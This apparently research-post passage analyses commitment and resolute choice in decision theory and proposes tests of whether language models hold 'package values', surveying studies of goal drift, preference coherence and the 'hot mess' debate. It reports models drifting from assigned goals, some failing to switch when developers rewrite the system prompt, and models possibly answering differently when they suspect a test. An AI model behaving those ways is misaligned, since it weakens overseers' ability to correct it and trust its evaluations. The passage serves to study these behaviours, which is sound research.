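Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that an intention not to reconsider can keep an agent to its plan. When someone has resolved to quit smoking, a craving makes smoking look reasonable, and if reconsidering is the only sensible way to end up smoking, the craving makes reconsidering look just as reasonable. Liberman would replace the intention not to reconsider with a desire, but *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that a desire has the same problem. The objection also applies to a language model that has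 "do not reopen the plan" in the same prompt as the plan, since an argument that leads the model to abandon one may lead it to abandon both. A separate program that blocks the trade could not be persuaded, but it would be a commitment device of the kind the sophisticated agent was willing to pay for.

The agent's case is less extreme than the toxin puzzle. Ginet, in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, notes that someone who makes an ordinary resolution expects any later change of mind to be a mistake, while someone who resolves to drink the toxin expects a change of mind to be correct. The agent starts out wanting to keep B after the event, so its case looks more like an ordinary resolution. It may still have regrets, because one time in eleven it will have turned down a million dollars and received nothing. According to another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Bratman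 later added a condition that you should be glad, at the end of the plan, that you kept to it, and in those cases the agent may not be.

### A bonus nobody foresaw

Suppose the 11% event occurs and the trader offers A plus a cash bonus that the agent never considered. If the agent's utility rises evenly from 1 at $1 million to 1.15 at $5 million, a $200,000 bonus makes the offer worth 1.0075 and a $2 million bonus makes it worth 1.075. The agent's response depends on its rule for reopening the plan.

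| Rule | $200,000 bonus | $2 million bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Never reopen the plan | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reopen it for anything new and compare present values | Accepts | Accepts |
| Reopen it for anything new and judge the offer from the start | Refuses | Accepts |

An agent that never reopens its plan keeps the benefit of commitment but misses good offers, such as an 11% chance of $3 million. Evaluated from the start, that offer is worth r(0.11) × 1.075 = 0.0626, more than the plan's 0.0605.

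An agent that decides whether to swap by comparing present values will break its commitment. It already preferred A to B before the bonus, so a single extra dollar will make it swap. A trader who knows this can add a dollar to every offer, and the agent ends up with a plan worth 0.0582, just as it would have without the commitment. If it foresees this, it will go back to paying the fee.

Under the last rule, the agent asks whether it would have planned to accept this offer if it had known about it from the start. An 11% chance of a sure prize with utility *x* is worth 0.0582*x*, which exceeds 0.0605 only if *x* is above 1.04. The agent should therefore refuse the offer unless the bonus is at least about $1.07 million. The trader can afford that bonus because B pays about $4.5 million on average, leaving an expected profit of roughly $2.5 million.

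Under a simpler rule, the agent would reopen the plan only for bonuses above a fixed limit and then compare present values. A limit of $1.07 million works just as well. With a limit of $500,000, the trader can offer a slightly larger bonus, and the agent will accept a plan worth only 0.0593.

The agent should apply the same kind of test to news about B. It has good reason to change its plan if the news is true and would have led it to a different plan at the start. In a direct choice, the agent prefers B to A only if the chance of $5 million is above 93%, but after the event, its plan to keep B still makes sense as long as the chance is above about 87.6%. If the agent learns that the chance has fallen from 10/11 to 80%, it should take A. If the trader reminds it that B might pay nothing, it should keep to the plan, because it already took that risk into account. The agent also has to check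 that any news is true, since the trader would profit from a false report.

### The cost of deciding early

An updateless agent goes further and commits to a single policy for every branch. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. One reason is trapped priors, here meaning starting beliefs that still guide the agent's policy after evidence has turned against them. The other is that agents with different starting beliefs may commit to conflicting policies.

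In the running example, suppose the agent discovers that an event it had thought was 11% likely had really been 90% likely. With those odds, planning to take A would have been worth 0.818 and planning to keep B 0.796. An agent whose policy is based on the original 11% still keeps B, while one that reconsiders its plan can correct the estimate and take A.

A commenter on the post argues that an updateless agent never has to ignore information. Its policy can specify what to do after each observation, for example to keep B unless the bonus exceeds $1.07 million or new evidence changes the odds. The post's author agrees but answers that the agent must still decide in advance which information its policy should respond to. Responding to reports about B helps if the reports are honest, but it also gives dishonest traders a reason to invent them. The agent could trust only reports signed by a bank,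 but it would have to choose that policy before learning whether traders can forge the signatures.

This is a drawback of committing early, but how serious it is depends on how much the plan leaves open. A list of responses gives the agent no guidance on an offer that isn't listed. With a stored standard, such as the 1.04 that a sure prize has to exceed, the agent can judge many unexpected offers, as long as the estimates behind the standard remain sound.

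### Whether software commits more cheaply than people

People find it hard to keep a resolution. Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use, and cites experiments in which people who had to control their emotions or thoughts had raised blood pressure and pulse rates. A program can refuse the thousandth offer as easily as the first. A developer can also test a rule on copies of the agent before relying on it, and let trading partners inspect the code, which should make them more willing to cooperate. Bratman similarly expects people to make lunch plans more readily with someone who rarely cancels.

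If an agent can easily be resolute, it has little reason to pay to stop itself from abandoning its plan. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove or penalize the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes Joe, who wants to choose fruit over cake in a cafeteria. A sophisticated Joe reduces his craving by drinking a litre of water beforehand, which makes him uncomfortable. A resolute Joe gets the fruit without the discomfort, much as the resolute agent keeps B without paying the fee.

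Code also helps when each lapse seems too small to matter. Andreou describes a saver who wants a comfortable retirement but would always rather leave the saving to a later self, since one contribution makes hardly any difference. An AI agent that has to check 10,000 records could reason the same way about each check. A program can keep the agent from skipping checks if it withholds the results until the agent has made every one.

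A developer can undo an AI agent's commitment to a plan by retraining the agent or rewriting its prompt, and a restart can erase a plan that exists only in the agent's context, the text the model is processing. Being able to inspect the model also helps traders, who can test their offers on a copy of it.

Software seems to have a clear advantage in storing a plan and refusing offers that the plan already covers. Its advantage is much smaller when something unforeseen happens, since a simple rule may not detect what has changed and the developer has to rely on the model's judgment again. Many language-model agents lack even the first advantage because they keep their plans as ordinary text.

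### How far language models drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. For example, an agent may keep searching for information it has already found, or an agent assigned to verify answers may reject good ones.

In a technical report on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a simulated stock portfolio to manage. The prompt told each model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, while news stories and emails argued for the opposite goal without ordering a change. The researchers ran each test 20 times and measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal, compared with a run without that pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%, for instance,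 scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another test, which resembled a two-stage plan, the agent first pursued profit as a step toward reducing emissions, then had to notice that it had reached its target and switch back to reducing emissions. Agents drifted more when the first stage was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its investment decisions in all 240 runs, including some with 64-step first stages. Agents drifted more by failing to sell their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

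To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first stage with meaningless filler of the same length, which produced much less drift in nearly every case. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests the models were copying patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If so, a plan that calls for the same action at every step should be easier to follow than one that calls for a sudden refusal, such as turning down a trade after accepting 50 good ones.

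Later models kept to their goals better under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the stock-trading simulation 10 times per test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently held to the original goal.

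In a similar takeover after a 32-step first stage, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated drift within ten steps. Most of the others knew the plan, the stage they had reached and the right goal, and they invested new money correctly, but they didn't carry out the plan because they kept the old shares. Results were better in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered fully from inherited drift.

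Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, partway through a run. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A developer who needs to correct an agent will prefer one that switches immediately, but anyone else who can edit the prompt can also make that agent abandon its plan.

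These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their goals came from a prompt. Neither study shows whether an agent that dislikes disappointment would turn down a guaranteed million that it currently prefers. Drift also doesn't amount to a move toward expected-utility maximization, because an agent that copies its recent behaviour has lost its plan but hasn't necessarily gained a consistent utility function.

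Commitment can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. Suppose the agent declines the fee and, if the event occurs, keeps B with probability *k* and otherwise gives in and takes A. With its usual penalty for disappointment, this is worth

(0.11 + 0.005*k*) / (1.89 + 0.01*k*)

At *k* = 0.9, the value is 0.0603, only about 0.0002 less than with perfect commitment. An agent that gives in one time in ten should therefore decline any fee above about $230, a tenth of the most the sophisticated agent would pay. But if a trader has found an offer that makes this agent give in every time, the one-in-ten average doesn't apply, and paying up to the full $2,300 becomes worthwhile again.

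## Testing a model for package values

Measuring how often an agent keeps to its plan isn't enough to show what the agent values. An expected-utility maximizer that assigns $5 million a utility of 1.15 keeps B after the 11% event, just as the resolute agent does, even though it has no package values. A developer needs to test several kinds of choice to tell the two agents apart.

### Outcomes, parts and wholes

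The developer has to fix the list of outcomes before looking at any answers, because the definition of an outcome can determine whether those answers violate independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that Allais choices stop violating it once an outcome includes what the agent would have got from another choice. In the running example, the outcome could be the money the agent holds at the end of a run.

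The developer then finds the agent's price for each deal alone and for the deals together by offering each option against various sums of money in separate conversations. The database agent would price copying at 0, switching at −5 and the pair at 10, so the pair is worth 15 more than the two deals priced separately. If each price has a standard error of 1, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7, so a gap of 15 is far too large to be chance. The questions should state that nobody else will do the missing step, because a model that assumes otherwise may put a high price on switching alone.

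A gap like this shows a package value across time, which an expected-utility maximizer can also have.

### Paired choices

To look for a package value across chance, the developer asks the model to choose between A and B, and in a separate conversation, between an 11% chance of A and an 11% chance of B.

| A or B | 11% chance of A or of B | What the pair of choices fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Expected utility, with $5 million worth less than 1.10 |
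| B | B | Expected utility, with $5 million worth more than 1.10 |
| A | B | The package value in the running example |
| B | A | A violation in the other direction, which rewarding the best of several attempts can produce |

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and this noise can look like a violation of expected-utility maximization. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer values $5 million at 1.05 and picks the first of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/0.02)), where *d* is how much more it values that option. It picks A over B 91% of the time, but it picks an 11% chance of A over an 11% chance of B 56% of the time, because the second pair is much closer in value.

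Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend counting someone as preferring an option only if they pick it more than half the time. By that standard the noisy agent prefers A in both cases, so the agent passes the test. They show that this "strong" test is not biased against expected utility under any random-choice model they consider. In 143 experiments with people, the test found the running example's pattern in 41% and the reverse in 7%.

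The choice of prizes and odds also affects how many trials the developer needs. With the same noise, the agent in the running example would pick A 89% of the time and the 11% chance of A 47% of the time. The developer would need about 1,200 trials to put that 47% two standard errors below half. If the developer replaces the 11% event with a fair coin and the $5 million with a prize worth 1.175, the figures become 74% and 35%, and 100 trials of each choice are enough. For open-weight models, the developer can avoid sampling noise by reading the scores the model gives each one-word answer, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does.

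### A money pump in three forms

The next step is to run the trader's scheme in three forms, each with a fee of $1,000, which is less than the $2,300 the sophisticated agent would pay. In the first form, the model is told about each offer only when it is made, in a fresh conversation that shows what the model holds and what it could have instead. In the second, the model is shown the whole schedule before its first choice and told that it will make the later choice in a fresh conversation without the schedule. In the third, the later conversation includes the schedule and a log of past offers, events and trades.

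| Agent | Offers unseen in advance | Offers announced | Offers announced, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | No fee, takes A | No fee, takes A | No fee, takes A |
| Sophisticated | No fee, takes A | Pays the fee | Pays the fee |
| Resolute | No fee, takes A | Pays the fee | No fee, keeps B |
| Expected utility, with $5 million worth 1.15 | No fee, keeps B | No fee, keeps B | No fee, keeps B |

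The resolute agent pays in the second form because it knows it will have lost its plan by the time it is offered the swap. Only the third form distinguishes it from the sophisticated agent. The developer can identify an agent that merely refuses to complete a money pump by adding the trader who charges twice. Such an agent refuses the second payment only if it has the log.

A control version should offer the lock-in with no later swap. None of these agents would pay for the lock-in in that case, so a model that does has probably misinterpreted the fee. The developer also needs many runs, since only about 110 in every 1,000 reach the swap. Making the event happen every time would require fewer runs, but the stated 11% would then be false, and a model that detected this might stop relying on the schedule.

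### After further training

The developer then trains two copies of the model further and repeats all the steps. The first copy learns from the average reward of its gambles, and the second gets the same amount of training on unrelated tasks. If the first copy switches to B in the direct choice and still prefers the 11% chance of B, while the second doesn't change, training on average reward has pushed the model toward independence. If both copies switch, something other than the reward for gambles is probably responsible. A copy that switches only for prizes used in its training may have memorized answers.

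The model might also still choose A directly but no longer keep B in the third form of the pump. It would then have kept its package value but lost its ability to stick to a plan. If the value the database agent places on the finished job fell from 10 toward −5, that would mean only that the agent had begun to value the steps separately.

### Wording, imitation and suspicion

A stable package value should stay the same when the question is reworded, for instance to describe B as a 1-in-11 chance of getting nothing. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, found that testing several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden.

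Imitation is harder to rule out, because the Allais prizes are famous and a model may have read how people respond to them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value. In one version, people preferred 28 units of the first to 26 of the second, which doesn't show that they like the first currency better. The models still favoured the first currency. When the researchers gave models scientific papers on loss aversion, the models' loss aversion varied with the strength each paper reported, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias.

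A developer can test whether a model is following reports about people by stating in some prompts that most people choose the 11% chance of A. A model that then switches to A is following those reports. The developer can also use unfamiliar prizes or remove the story, as *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) did by giving models a purely mathematical version of each decision. But a model could have learned from human writing to dislike disappointment and still have a stable package value. A forecast therefore depends on whether the model applies that value to new prizes and keeps it when the prompt reports that most people make the opposite choice.

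A model that suspects it is being tested may choose what it thinks the tester wants. To check for this, the developer can hide the same gamble in ordinary work, such as a choice between a reliable supplier and a risky one, and compare the model's choices there with its choices in an openly labelled test. The developer can also adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to study reward-seeking, by training one copy of the model to believe that testers favour option A and another to believe that they favour option B.

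### Coherence and scale

The best-known evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, to see how well a single ranking explained each model's choices.

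The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The researchers also compared each model's utility for a lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank when the model had to infer the chances, as with an election. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

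The lottery result is the closest of these to a test of expected utility, but a small average gap doesn't rule out a violation of independence. For the agent in the running example, the gaps for A, B and the 11% chance of each are 0, 0.087, 0.052 and 0.055. They average only 0.048, about 4% of the distance between its worst and best prizes, but the agent still reverses its preference, which paired choices would reveal.

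### How stable the preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues changed the questions' language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put software logs before them. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. Five models made the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They made more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

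When the writing task changed, the broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift that size, a model that valued one life in one region as much as 10 in another might value it as much as 4 or 25 in a different writing task. In a related experiment on ranking countries, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context. A developer should present both pairs of gambles within the same task, because a change of task could produce a reversal by itself.

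Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisited a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. With a rating scale that included a neutral option, the countries' scores became more uniform. *Utility Engineering* had itself reported a related problem. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first, but it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The paper treats such answers as indifference and averages over both orders. But an agent with a gap in its preferences could give the same answers. Raising the $3,000 slightly would help to distinguish indifference from a gap, as the extra dollar did for the traveller choosing between Austin and Boston.

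Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement, but across 16 model configurations this held for only 59.5% of the series on average. The models could usually identify the better version, picking it about 97% of the time when two versions were compared directly. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was less consistent than the middle one, but letting models reason first improved consistency at every size.

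This standard is strict because one reversal among seven versions fails the whole series. Most series rose overall, so the results fit a real but uneven preference better than they fit random answers.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest a reason for the unevenness. They tested seven open-weight models on which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope lasts longer. No single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices, even when the prompt and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better, as it would for the company board whose votes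 formed a cycle. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking.

A mixture of expected-utility maximizers could therefore explain cyclic choices, but it couldn't by itself produce the reversal in the running example. Suppose each answer comes from one maximizer, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Each maximizer prefers A to B exactly when it prefers an 11% chance of A to an 11% chance of B. The share of answers for A would therefore be the same in both questions, so the majority could not reverse.

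A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in only 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from actions with uncertain results and found that these described models' later actions much better than stated preferences did. The money-pump test should therefore have the model make the swap during a task, rather than answer a question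 about what it would prefer.

### Tests of the axioms

How well models satisfy transitivity depends on the subject. Models ranked investments consistently in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, but those investments differed only in expected return and standard deviation. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles in short scenarios, and 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one. Only 8 of the 60 sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to make the same choice at least nine times in ten, and 6 of those were GPT-5.2's.

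Independence has had less attention. The investment study tested a different condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding a third option to a menu rather than mixing two gambles with a third. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. In separate tests of risky choice, a small Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on chose almost exactly by expected value. A model that chooses this way would seldom show the running example's pattern, at least when a question states the chances and prizes plainly.

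Some of the axiom tests gave the model a clear goal, though, and a model told to maximize money can satisfy independence just by following instructions. The same Qwen3 model also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. This might be a package value across chance, or the model might have expected the unknown odds to be worse. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it refused every gamble, so even its attitude to stated odds depended on the prompt.

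### Whether capable systems are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) "hot mess theory of intelligence" appears to contradict *Utility Engineering*. It proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other creatures and organizations by intelligence, and separate groups ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions rather than actual behavior, and people may notice conflicting aims more easily in a famous person or a company than in an insect.

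Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, on an experimental version. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all had a higher share of variance on questions that took them longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the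 hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance.

Because the measure is variance's share of the error, it can rise while a model improves. A weak model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 scores 25%. A better one with 0.02 and 0.03 scores 60%, although its variance is less than a third as large. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a high score could therefore still coherently pursue a bad goal, and that a rock would count as extremely coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the paper's experiments also fit other conclusions.

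The two findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged repeated answers and checked whether the averages fitted one ranking of outcomes. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation that this averaging removes, mostly on tasks with a correct answer. A model could always prefer a working database to a broken one when asked, and still break the database in a different way each time it works on it.

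Neither measure detects a package value across chance. The resolute agent keeps B in every run, so its choices have no variance, yet it violates independence. An expected-utility maximizer that makes random mistakes will show a lot of variance, even though its underlying preferences satisfy independence.

### Where a model's coherence comes from

Even if a model passed every test, the results would not explain why it was coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suggest that this is because the models were trained on overlapping text. If so, the models may have learned much of their coherence from human writing, without any pressure from money pumps, competition or computing costs.

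Comparing models before and after the later stages of training might help, but the existing comparisons disagree. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text passed 10.1% of the series, while the finished model passed 79.5% with reasoning off. But they scored the first version by its exact probabilities, so any dip counted as a failure, while the finished model's 20 answers per question could easily tie. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* and found violations of transitivity only in the versions trained for chat and instructions.

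Developers can deliberately train preferences into a model. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly, which also reduced its political bias on new questions, and the investment study trained a model to have preset levels of risk tolerance. Both targeted the desired preferences directly, so neither shows what happens to a package value when a developer trains a model for something else, such as writing software. Training two copies from the same starting point would separate the effect of a reward from what the model had already learned from text, but none of these studies did so for a package value across chance.
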